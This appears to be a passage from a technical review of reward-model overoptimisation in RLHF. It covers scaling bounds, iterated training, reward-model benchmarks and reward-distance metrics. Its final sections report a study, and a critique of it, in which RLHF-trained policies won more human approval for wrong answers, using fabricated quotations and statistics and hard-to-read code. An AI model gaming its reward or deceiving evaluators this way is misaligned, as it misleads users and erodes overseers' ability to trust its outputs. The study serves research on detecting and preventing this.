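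A strong penalty can also stop a policy well before its peak. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies and rated them with a 32-billion-parameter gold model. Lowering the penalty's weight, β, from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the best gold rating from under 400 Elo points to over 1,100. They didn't test a smaller β, so they don't know where the improvement would have ended.

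How developers apply the penalty may also matter. In tests reported in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), periodically replacing the penalty's reference policy with the current policy gave better gold scores than a fixed penalty or one that weakened over time.

### How much gain a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use, the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of min(ln M, K). More precisely, they prove that

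gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The proof assumes that gold scores follow a bell curve.

The K inside the minimum limits how much a policy can gain for a given KL divergence. When n is large, the best of n random draws from a normal distribution is about σ√(2 ln n) above the mean. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of roughly ln n, so its gain is about σ√(2K). No other policy with the same KL divergence can exceed this limit, however good the reward model.

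The term with M describes the limit on what anyone can learn from the comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, about 2pM of them relevant to the prompt. In the theory, every answer's score is independent, so the comparisons contain no information about answers outside them, and the best guess is that those answers have average scores. Even a policy that could move any distance would do no better than choosing the best of the 2pM relevant answers.

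The smaller limit applies. While K is well below ln(pM), the policy can gain by moving further. Once K passes ln(pM), the comparisons can't support any more improvement, and further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting K grow in line with ln(pM). The bound only levels off, so it can't be used to predict how far the gold score will fall if a developer keeps optimising.

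If every answer is relevant to the prompt (p = 1), the data limit is σ√(2 × 8.7), or 4.2σ, with 3,000 comparisons and σ√(2 × 13.3), or 5.2σ, with 300,000. A hundred times as much data raises the limit by only about a quarter. The size of this increase depends heavily on p. If one answer in a thousand is relevant, the same increase in data raises the limit by about 80%, from 2.0σ to 3.6σ. Because nobody can measure p directly, a developer can use the rule to see how the stopping point should change with more data, but not to calculate the stopping point itself.

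To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them into 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons, then measured the best gold score they could achieve on 128 new prompts by using each proxy to choose from up to 8,192 answers.

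For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in that best score, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. But plain ln M explained 99.0%, so the data for this proxy don't show which of the two logarithmic formulas is better. For the two larger proxies, the square root of ln M fitted significantly better than ln M. The researchers also sampled the gold model's choices from a Bradley-Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of the labels. The same formula still fitted, though slightly less closely.

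All the test answers were new to the proxies, but in the theory a proxy learns nothing about new answers from comparisons. The proxies must have learned features that carry over to them, which the theory represents only loosely through p. The experiment therefore supports the shape of the curve more than the explanation for it. The gold scores also departed from a bell curve on the four prompts the researchers examined. The researchers selected from sampled answers or reweighted them, and left tests with trained policies and human preferences to future work.

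### Repeating the process over several rounds

Gao and colleagues also estimated the gain from refitting the reward model to the policy's new answers over k rounds, assuming each round covered an equal part of d and nothing else changed. The final gold score would rise by b × d × ln k. Returns should diminish quickly, since the second round would add 0.69 × b × d but the fourth only 0.29 × b × d.

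In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, 70-million-parameter proxies and a 410-million-parameter policy. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and eventually fell below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed each round, but the gains flattened after about three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained in every variant they used.

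Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best, but it gives the reward model more data as well as newer data. Using only the latest round's comparisons also beat a single round by a wide margin, so fresh examples of the policy's behaviour seem to help even when the amount of data stays the same.

Restarting each round from the original policy was safest. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy instead, it didn't recover from overoptimisation, and its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round. A better reward model can't easily fix a policy that has already lost most of its variety.

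Repeated rounds of ranking and training can also make a fault worse before they help. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes five rounds in which GPT-4.1 ranked the policy's new answers. An unwanted bias grew as quickly in the second and third rounds as in the first. By the fifth round, training had largely stopped amplifying the bias, but the policy's win rate also improved less.

### Raters who never tire or change their minds

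Unlike human raters, a gold model always gives the same answer the same score, and it isn't affected by fatigue, time pressure or a confident tone. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such differences matter by training policies on three sets of preferences, which came from crowdworkers, a single GPT-4 prompt, and 13 varied simulated raters with 25% of their choices reversed at random.

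As optimisation continued, win rates rose and then fell with the crowdworkers and the noisy simulation, but didn't fall with the single GPT-4 prompt. Dubois and colleagues say this leads to "the false conclusion" that developers can optimise for much longer. GPT-4's answers agreed with the human majority about as often as another person's did, so a simple agreement test would not have revealed the problem. But its answers varied much less, scoring 0.1 on a measure of inconsistency, compared with 0.35 for the crowdworkers.

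Gao and colleagues' gold model was just as consistent, and their policies still became overoptimised. Overoptimisation therefore doesn't require inconsistent raters, but the peak may well come later in a gold experiment than it would with real raters. The simulation was more reliable for comparing methods. Its noisy version ranked them almost exactly as people did (rank correlation 0.98), although it underestimated the win rates of several methods.

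Adding random reversals makes a simulated rater less consistent, but it doesn't reproduce mistakes that most raters share, such as believing the invented council vote in the bridge summary. The gold model may have learned such mistakes. Suppose it was trained on the choices of hurried raters and scores the summary with the invented vote higher. A proxy trained on its labels will learn the same preference, so as the policy invents more votes, both scores will rise and the experiment will show no overoptimisation. The experiment can't detect a gap between the human rating and the intended reward, because it only compares the training reward with a stand-in for the human rating. Gao and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their work.

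One of the paper's examples shows how a gold score can be wrong. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy scored an answer about a tornado above "A sponge", and the gold model correctly scored the tornado answer lower. But with 30,000 draws, the proxy's top-scoring answer was about a pothole that lets water damage passing vehicles. The gold model gave this answer 0.55 and "A sponge" 0.48, so the pothole answer counts as an improvement on the chart.

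*APLOT* (2025), which proposes a new way to train reward models, blurs this distinction. It says that the average score from a 27-billion-parameter gold model "reflects the true quality" of the chosen answers, but the score is only that model's estimate of their quality.

Raychev and colleagues fitted their gold model to votes on Reddit stories, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. People wrote all the stories in those pairs, so the 79% may not hold for stories from a heavily optimised policy. In one setting with high gold ratings, 94% of the policy's stories had the same opening line. A reader might have liked any one of these stories but would probably have complained about the repetition after seeing twenty.

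The gold model mostly favoured policies trained by reward models that gave a verdict immediately over policies trained by reward models that reasoned first. As a check, a different language model also compared stories from the two groups. It preferred the first group's stories in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to confirm the finding. This second judge came from the same model family as the gold model and the proxies, so the three may share some biases.

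A second judge can also show when a policy has learned to produce outputs that the gold model in particular scores highly. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) counts a policy as "hacked" if its gold results improve while its results with GPT-4 as judge get worse. This test works only if the two judges have different weaknesses.

Results from real products suggest that the gap between reward models and people can be large even after light optimisation. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) compares each version of a production chat model with the one before. The reward model predicted win rates of 53.6% to 57.6%, but human evaluators gave 50.2% to 52.5%. After one version got worse, the developers decided to keep the reward model's predicted win rate below 65%, and ideally at about 60%. They based this limit on their own successes and failures, so another product would need its own limit.

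*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) uses repeated human ratings instead of a gold model to predict how much people will gain from optimisation before any is done. The method covers only small KL divergences, so it can't locate a peak that comes after heavy optimisation.

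## Reward-model benchmarks and the policies they predict

Training a policy and asking people to judge it takes time and money, so developers usually test the reward model first. They take pairs of outputs that people have already compared and measure the reward model's accuracy, which is the share of pairs where it scores the preferred output higher. A developer with two reward models needs to know whether the more accurate one will also produce the better policy.

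### How the more accurate reward model can train the worse policy

The test pairs are fixed, but the policy changes during training, and the optimiser favours any output that the reward model overrates. If such an output is rare in the test pairs, it hardly affects accuracy, but optimisation can make it common in the policy's outputs.

This example compares two reward models on the bridge summaries, with the same starting mix (49% accurate, 49% vague and 2% with the invented vote) and the same intended rewards (0.9, 0.6 and 0.4). Reward model A always ranks accurate summaries above vague ones but scores summaries with the invented vote highest. Reward model B always ranks summaries with the invented vote last, but for one article in five it ranks the vague summary above the accurate one.

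Suppose the test uses random pairs of the policy's summaries and skips pairs of the same kind. Only 7.5% of the remaining pairs include an invention, so A is 92% accurate and B is 82% accurate. Best-of-n then gives these average intended rewards:

| Summaries drawn per article | Chosen by A (92% accurate) | Chosen by B (82% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 16 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
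| 100 | 0.47 | 0.84 |

With four draws per article, A, the more accurate reward model, is slightly better. With 100 draws, the draws include an invention for 87% of articles, and A selects it every time. If inventions were ten times rarer, A's accuracy would rise to 99%, but with 1,000 draws it would still select an invention for 86% of articles.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. With a KL coefficient β of 0.1, a gap of 1 point multiplies the odds of the better answer by about 22,000, while a gap of 0.01 multiplies them by only 1.1, yet both count equally toward accuracy. A developer could lower β to compensate for small gaps, but not if the gaps were tiny on some prompts and large on others. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) finds that a reward model's accuracy and how widely its scores vary among a policy's answers to the same prompt both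 affect training.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found a weak positive correlation between reward-model accuracy and the resulting policy's performance in a synthetic setting. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

### Which scores predicted people's votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, checked benchmark scores against votes on real policies. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, includes 16,038 human preferences from Chatbot Arena between answers by 20 language models. It also has 2,555 prompts, such as mathematics and coding problems, whose answers a program can check, with 32 responses to each. The researchers calculated 12 metrics, seven from the human preferences and five from the checkable answers.

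They then trained a policy with each of nine reward models:

1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the starting policy, wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts.
2. Each reward model scored all the responses. For every prompt, the researchers paired its favourite with a response from a randomly chosen rank.
3. They trained a copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs, using direct preference optimisation.
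4. Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes on the nine policies and three unmodified models.

The best policy scored 1216, compared with 1178 for the starting policy. On the Arena's Elo-like scale, a lead of that size means winning about 55% of votes. Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement, including the largest, which had 340 billion parameters. A policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model beat one trained with a 20-billion-parameter model from the same family by 31 points.

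Accuracy on individual human preferences predicted these results best. The benchmark's correlation with the Arena scores reached 0.77, or about 0.80 when the researchers gave most weight to each reward model's weakest prompt categories. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a reward model's weakness in any one category, even when the model's average accuracy is good.

A reward model's accuracy in ranking the 20 language models had almost no correlation with the votes. A ranking averages thousands of comparisons, so many individual errors cancel out. GPT-4o, used as a judge, agreed with the human choice in 67.7% of pairs, yet its ranking of the 20 models had a correlation of 0.96 with the human ranking. A policy in training learns from scores for individual answers, where the errors don't cancel.

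Accuracy on checkable answers predicted the policies' results less well than accuracy on human preferences, although mathematics did well for a single subject. One reward model preferred the correct program to an incorrect one only 44% of the time, which is below chance, but the policy trained on it came third in the votes. That is less surprising given that most voters weren't testing code. The benchmark and the votes also came from the same website, so a reward model that favored the style its users liked would do well on both. When the researchers adjusted the Arena scores for style, the correlations with human-preference metrics fell slightly, while those with correctness metrics didn't change.

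With only nine reward models, the usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 is wide, running from about 0.2 to 0.95. Choosing the best of many metrics also inflates the estimate. Training used a fixed set of the starting policy's responses, which leaves less room for overoptimisation than reinforcement learning does.

In the same experiment, the votes correlated negatively with scores on RewardBench, an older and widely used benchmark. The researchers had deliberately chosen reward models that did well on RewardBench, so this result may be weak evidence of how well the benchmark separates good reward models from bad ones.

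### RewardBench 2 and the reward model's origins

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Five categories test factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, following precise instructions and staying on topic. A sixth tests whether a reward model treats equally good answers alike, such as "red" and "green" when the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow.

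The benchmark predicted best-of-n performance well. The researchers used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers from a fixed policy, and the correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87.

They also ran reinforcement learning with 17 reward models, always starting from the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT. Its average score on nine standard tests was 54.1 before this training. These are five of the 17 (the last two columns use different sets of tests, so they aren't comparable with each other):

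| Reward model built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork and Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu only | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, labels reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

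Of the 17 reward models, the Llama-based one had the highest benchmark score and the best result in best-of-16 sampling, but reinforcement learning with it barely improved the policy. Training with a Tulu-based reward model that scored 23 points lower on the benchmark raised the policy's score by six points. The reward models in the top two rows were trained on the same preference data, so the main difference between them is the starting model. The Skywork-only row suggests a different mismatch, between the reward model's training data and the reinforcement learning prompts, which came from the Tulu data.

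Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should share its origins with the policy, and they advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model. The gap remained when they weakened the KL penalty. They don't establish its cause, although one possibility is that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model. Only three of the 17 reward models were built on Llama, only two used Skywork data alone, and every run started from the same policy, so the size of the effect in other setups is uncertain.

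A low benchmark score was still a useful warning of a poor policy. The reward models trained on reversed labels scored badly on the benchmark and produced the worst policies, except for one policy that beat those from two of the Llama-based models. Among the nine Tulu-based models with matching prompts and normal labels, benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, so choosing the top scorer on the benchmark would have gained nothing. The results are for each policy's best checkpoint, so they can't show which reward models would have led to a decline later in training.

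Other studies have looked for a better score than accuracy. *R-Align* (2026) examined reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Accuracy correlated only 0.22 to 0.38 with the performance of the resulting policies, while a score based on both the verdict and the reasoning reached 0.92 to 0.96. On one of the three benchmarks, all the accuracies lay between 73% and 76%, a range so narrow that any correlation would be hard to find. The comparison also includes the reward models that the paper proposes, so part of the high correlation may reflect a general difference between those models and the others.

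Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants. Across six reward models, the benchmark's rank correlation with results after reinforcement learning was 0.37. They call the benchmark a faithful predictor of policy quality, but this correlation is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which requires about 0.89 with six models.

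### The distance between two rewards

Another approach compares the reward model with a different reward instead of with human choices. Two rewards can give very different numbers and still lead to the same best policy. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. Adding a reward for each step a robot takes towards a door and subtracting the same amount for each step back doesn't change it either, because the two cancel when the robot goes back and forth. Researchers call this second change potential shaping.

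EPIC, the distance that Gleave and colleagues devised, removes such differences before comparing the rewards. If R is the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a, the adjusted reward is

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S, A and S′ are a random state, action and next state, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Any shaping payment appears in both the first term and the average, and cancels. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of moves:

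distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 between equivalent rewards, 0.71 between unrelated ones and 1 between opposite ones. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits how much worse a policy can do by following one reward instead of the other. The limit is proportional to the distance multiplied by K, which measures how much more often certain moves occur under the best policies than in the test set. If a policy often makes a move that almost never occurs in the test set, K is very large and the limit is too loose to be useful.

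They built a reward called Mirage to demonstrate this. An agent had to go around a wall to reach a goal, and Mirage matched the true reward everywhere except near a false goal on the other side of the wall, where it was higher. On moves from a random policy, which seldom got that far, Mirage looked better than a reward learned from preferences: its distance from the true reward was 0.017, compared with 0.069. But the policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4, while the policy trained on the preference reward scored −5.6. When they added moves from an expert to those from the random policy, the test set covered the false goal, and Mirage's distance rose to 0.40.

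EPIC can check a reward model only against a known true reward. When there isn't one, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward models trained by different methods and trusting the largest group that agree. That helps only if the methods don't make the same error.

### Scoring a reward against human rankings

The trajectory alignment coefficient, which *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced, replaces the true reward with human preferences between trajectories, meaning whole sequences of behaviour. The reward ranks each pair by the total it gives, and the coefficient measures how well the two sets of rankings agree. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives the formula:

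coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that only the reward ties, and Y is the number that only the person ties. Without ties, the coefficient is twice the accuracy minus one, so 80% accuracy gives 0.6. It therefore has the same weakness as accuracy when a policy moves beyond the test pairs.

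The coefficient also needs enough comparisons. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote reward functions for a racing game, and the researchers used the coefficient to discard the worst half before training. They later checked whether it predicted which trained agents a judge would prefer, and found that it did clearly better than chance only after about 100 preferences. Their main experiment had collected just 10 per round for at most four rounds, so they concluded that the filter had probably had little effect.

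Sampling error explains much of this. If a reward agrees with 70% of preferences, its coefficient is 0.4, with a standard error of 0.29 after 10 comparisons and 0.09 after 100, so 10 comparisons can't reliably distinguish this reward from one that agrees with 60%.

The figure of 100 may be too low for other uses. A vision-language model, rather than a person, supplied the preferences and the evaluations of the trained agents. The researchers also tested the predictions on all 400 preferences, apparently including those used to calculate the coefficient.

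### Policies ranked in advance

Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference, propose the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient. It asks a reward to rank a series of policies, from poor to expert, without anyone knowing the true reward:

1. An algorithm estimates from the preferred trajectories how valuable each action is if an expert takes over afterwards.
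2. A second policy learns to imitate the rejected trajectories.
3. Repeated updates make this policy more likely to choose the actions with high estimated values, and the researchers save several versions along the way.
4. The reward under test ranks the saved policies, and the coefficient is the rank correlation with the order in which the updates produced them.

With five policies, a reward that swaps the best two scores 0.9, and one that reverses the whole order scores −1.

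The order is right only if the preferred trajectories come from a policy that is optimal under the true reward. Wang and colleagues prove that each exact update then improves the policy. They made sure the assumption held in their experiments by training the expert on a known reward and taking the rejected trajectories from an earlier, weaker version. They tested five hand-built rewards on a grid puzzle and a simulated running robot:

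| Reward under test | New coefficient, puzzle | New coefficient, robot | Trajectory alignment coefficient, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 |
| True reward with shaping | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Small bonus for a side goal | 0.64 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Large bonus for a side goal | 0.48 | 0.52 | 1 |
| Constant (puzzle) or random (robot) | −0.94 | −0.93 | −1 |

The older coefficient gave equally perfect scores to rewards that the new one distinguished, probably because comparing an expert with a mediocre policy is too easy a test. The strongly negative score for a random reward is puzzling, since scores for random rankings should average about zero.

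The assumption is much less plausible for language models. Developers often compare two answers from the same policy, so there is no expert to imitate and no separate policy that produced the rejected answers. The preferred answer may only be the less bad one. If hurried raters prefer the summary with the invented vote, the method will treat inventing votes as expert behaviour. Each later policy in the series will invent more, and a reward model that gives invented votes high rewards will score close to 1.

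Even with a real expert, the series contains only policies between the rejected one and the expert. A Mirage-style reward could rank them all correctly if none went near the false goal. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a high score is a reason to trust a reward only on behaviour that the trajectories cover.

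## Human approval and correctness in question answering and programming

To measure how often people approve wrong answers, researchers need tasks with answers known to them but not to a hurried rater. Wen and colleagues used learned or simulated human judgement to train policies on two such tasks. They then asked people to judge the outputs and compared those judgements with the known answers.

### Two tasks and three training rewards

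The question-answering task used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. Three to five people with no time limit had established the right answer to each question. Wen and colleagues kept two of the four answer options, the right one and the wrong one with the most votes. The policy had to choose an option and write an argument for it. R* was 1 if the policy chose correctly and 0 if it didn't, regardless of the quality of the argument.

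The programming task used APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems. The policy wrote a Python program for each problem, and R* was 1 only if the program passed all of that problem's tests. Problems had 34 tests on average.

The starting policies were small models with 7 billion parameters that had learned to imitate good answers and programs. Reinforcement learning then optimised them for one of three training rewards:

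- For question answering, a task-specific reward model learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments in an earlier study of AI debate.
- Also for question answering, a general reward model learned from about 38,700 Chatbot Arena votes.
- For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, meaning the ones that the starting policy's programs passed most often.

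The programming reward imitates people in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. Its outputs correlated at 0.59 with the human ratings, almost as high as the correlation between two human raters.

For the final evaluation, Wen and colleagues hired 45 people through Upwork to judge answers and kept 35 after a practice round, dropping those who were often wrong, especially if they agreed with every argument. They kept 10 of 20 students to judge programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and could read the passage. Those judging programs had ten minutes for each and a tool for running their own tests. Evaluators judged outputs from both the starting policy and the trained one on 250 questions from each dataset, without knowing which policy had produced each output.

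Each evaluator rated their confidence that the output was correct on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%, and any rating above 50% counted as approval. Evaluators earned $3 for a correct verdict on a question and $1.50 for a wrong one. They therefore had more reason to be careful than most public voters, who often spend only about a minute, as Wen and colleagues point out.

### More approval, about the same correctness

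Training barely changed correctness in any of the three setups, but approval rose in all of them:

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Question answering, general | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

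The error rate is the share of outputs that evaluators misjudged, either by accepting an incorrect one or by rejecting a correct one. It reached 58.5% with the task-specific reward model, worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. This is partly because the scoring counts an evaluator who was unsure about a correct answer as having rejected it.

The approval and error rates can be combined to estimate how much of the extra approval went to wrong outputs. Approving one more wrong output raises both rates, while approving one more right output raises approval and lowers the error rate. If correctness doesn't change, the share of outputs that are wrong but approved therefore rises by half the sum of the two increases. For programming, that is half of 14.3 + 14.4, or about 14.4 points, which accounts for all of the extra approval. For question answering with the general reward model, wrong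 answers account for 8.4 of the 9.4 extra points. With the task-specific reward model, approval of wrong answers rose by 10.8 points and approval of right answers fell by 4.8. Correctness did change slightly, and each point of improvement would lower the figures for wrong outputs by half a point.

### What the false positive rate isolates

The false positive rate covers only wrong outputs:

false positive rate = wrong outputs that evaluators approved / all wrong outputs

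Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on the questions that both the starting policy and the trained policy got wrong. Without this restriction, the rate could rise even if the policy had become no more convincing. Suppose the starting policy gets 20 easy questions and 20 hard ones wrong, and evaluators approve 20% of the wrong answers to easy questions and 60% of those to hard ones. The overall rate is then 40%. If training corrects all the easy answers and changes nothing else, the rate rises to 60%, because only the wrong answers to hard questions are left. On the 20 questions that both policies got wrong, the rate is 60% before and after training.

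In question answering, the restriction makes the comparison very clean because each question had only two options. When both policies were wrong, they had chosen the same option, and only their arguments differed.

Two wrong programs can differ more in how close they are to correct. The training reward favoured programs that handle simple inputs, so a wrong program from the trained policy might have been closer to correct and partly deserved the evaluators' approval. In one pair, the trained policy's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the starting policy's passed none. In another, the trained policy's program passed 26.8% and the starting policy's passed 58.3%, yet evaluators were still more easily fooled by the trained policy's program.

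Approval of correct programs stayed about the same, and approval of correct answers fell with the task-specific reward model. These results don't fit another possible explanation for a higher false positive rate, that evaluators had become more lenient about everything.

Each false positive rate is based on about 100 questions, so each increase has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The increases are 2.7 to 3.5 times that size, though this ignores that each person judged many outputs. Wen and colleagues also compared each evaluator's error rate on the two policies. The error rate was higher on the trained policy for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming. The programming result is the least certain statistically (p = 0.049) because it comes from only ten students.

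### How a wrong answer won approval

One question asked about the possible effect of redirecting funds towards open-access journals, which are free to read. The right answer was that it could improve publications overall, but both policies chose the wrong answer, that it would bring publishers more money. The starting policy argued in general terms that publishers might attract more authors and collect more fees. The trained policy presented what looked like quotations from the passage, with named researchers and an estimate that open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the British economy. An evaluator wrote: "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

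Wen and colleagues describe the statistics as fabricated. Even if they were real, they would support a different conclusion, because a gain to the national economy is not evidence about publishers' income.

The starting policy invented evidence too, but it was sometimes irrelevant, and some of the policy's arguments switched from defending one option to defending the other. The trained policy argued more consistently. In programming, the trained policy's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas the starting policy's wrong programs typically failed the first. The trained policy's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on their tests instead of following the code.

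Evaluators seem to have tried at least as hard with the trained policies as with the starting ones. They used the full three minutes per question for both policies. For programs, they spent an average of 558 seconds on the trained policy's work and 540 on the starting policy's, and they wrote slightly more tests, with more variety, for the trained policy.

Wen and colleagues also trained policies directly on R* and had people judge their answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and people mistook wrong answers for correct ones much less often than after training on the human-like rewards. Reinforcement learning alone therefore didn't make the answers misleading.

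They also trained a classifier on the policy's internal activations to look for a warning sign. The same approach almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF policy. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) concludes from this result that a classifier's failure doesn't show that the model has no internal signal of the fabrication, because the classifier may only have failed to transfer from one task to another.

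### Stories the policy couldn't read

Wen and colleagues presented their paper at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, in 2025. In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that errors in the training setup had probably caused much of the effect. ICLR's 2026 blog track published a version of their reply.

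The first attempt to build on the experiment reproduced its main training result: the training reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained policy gave the same letter for about 98% of its answers, A in some runs and B in others. Before training, the policy answered B 88.5% of the time.

This may be because the code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still determined the answer unambiguously, and it judged that 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples did not. This test is strict, since a partial story might still allow a good guess, but the policy usually had little basis for choosing correctly.

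The reward model received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but not the story. It could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text. In the bridge example, this would be like training on the verdicts of a rater who has no access to the news article, so inventing a quotation would not lower the policy's reward.

Chandna and colleagues then retrained the policy with the general reward model, after making three changes:

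- They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model.
- They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts.
- They had the policy reason before answering, and gave the reward model new instructions to judge whether the answer was correct and to distrust quotations that didn't match the story.

Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% this time. In the original experiment, it went from about 52% to about 50%, the score expected from guessing.

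In another run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but went back to the shortened stories and a reward model without the story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the training reward rose, so the original decline also depended on the older model or the older instructions. They didn't test which. They say that reward hacking had "already" disappeared in this run, meaning that the true reward no longer fell. This test is narrower than the one in the original paper, which was mainly about approval rising while correctness stayed flat. A policy that learns almost nothing about the answers while its reward rises could still be getting better at persuasion.

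### What the reply leaves standing

In their reply, Chandna and colleagues retrained only one of the three setups, partly because each run took eight high-end processors about three days. They also didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows how convincing the corrected policy's wrong answers are.

A policy can become more accurate and also more misleading when it is wrong. If the corrected policy is wrong 28% of the time and people approve 70% of those wrong answers, about 20% of its outputs are wrong but approved. The starting policy was wrong about 48% of the time and people approved 46.7% of those answers, which gives 22%. The corrected policy would then do slightly less harm overall, although each error would be harder to catch.

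The criticism applies less to the programming result. The experiment's code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read. But Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The policy received most problems in full, and the reward depended on whether the code worked, if only on two easy tests. That is a crude way to train, but weak tests are a realistic problem. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro found tests in a real benchmark that check too little.

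Chandna and colleagues included a response from the original authors, who said they had deliberately hidden the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They hadn't prompted or trained the policy to deceive anyone, and they described the work as a "model organism", a system that researchers build with a known flaw to study its effects. They added that popular training software often truncates text, and that companies with less computing power than the leading labs may well have the same problem.

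The argument about time has some merit. A passage of 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes to read at a typical speed, so an evaluator with three minutes can't read it all. But the evaluator can still search it for a quotation, which the reward model couldn't do. The evaluator's lack of time is also no reason to show the policy, which writes the answer, only a tenth of the story.

The original paper also gave a different impression, saying that the effect emerged from "standard, innocuous practices" and contrasting this with earlier studies whose rewards were designed to be hacked. Chandna and colleagues say that the paper never mentions the missing information. An appendix table does list the reward model's inputs without a passage, but it lists the policy's inputs the same way, so a reader could hardly have learned from it which of them received the passage.

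The human measurements remain valid because they don't depend on why the policies wrote as they did. Paid, screened evaluators approved more wrong outputs after training, and approval alone would have made every trained policy look like an improvement. But the claim that ordinary RLHF produces this effect is much weaker than it seemed, at least for question answering. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user ratings. They doubt, though, that the experiment shows how strong the incentive is when developers train on paid annotators' judgements.

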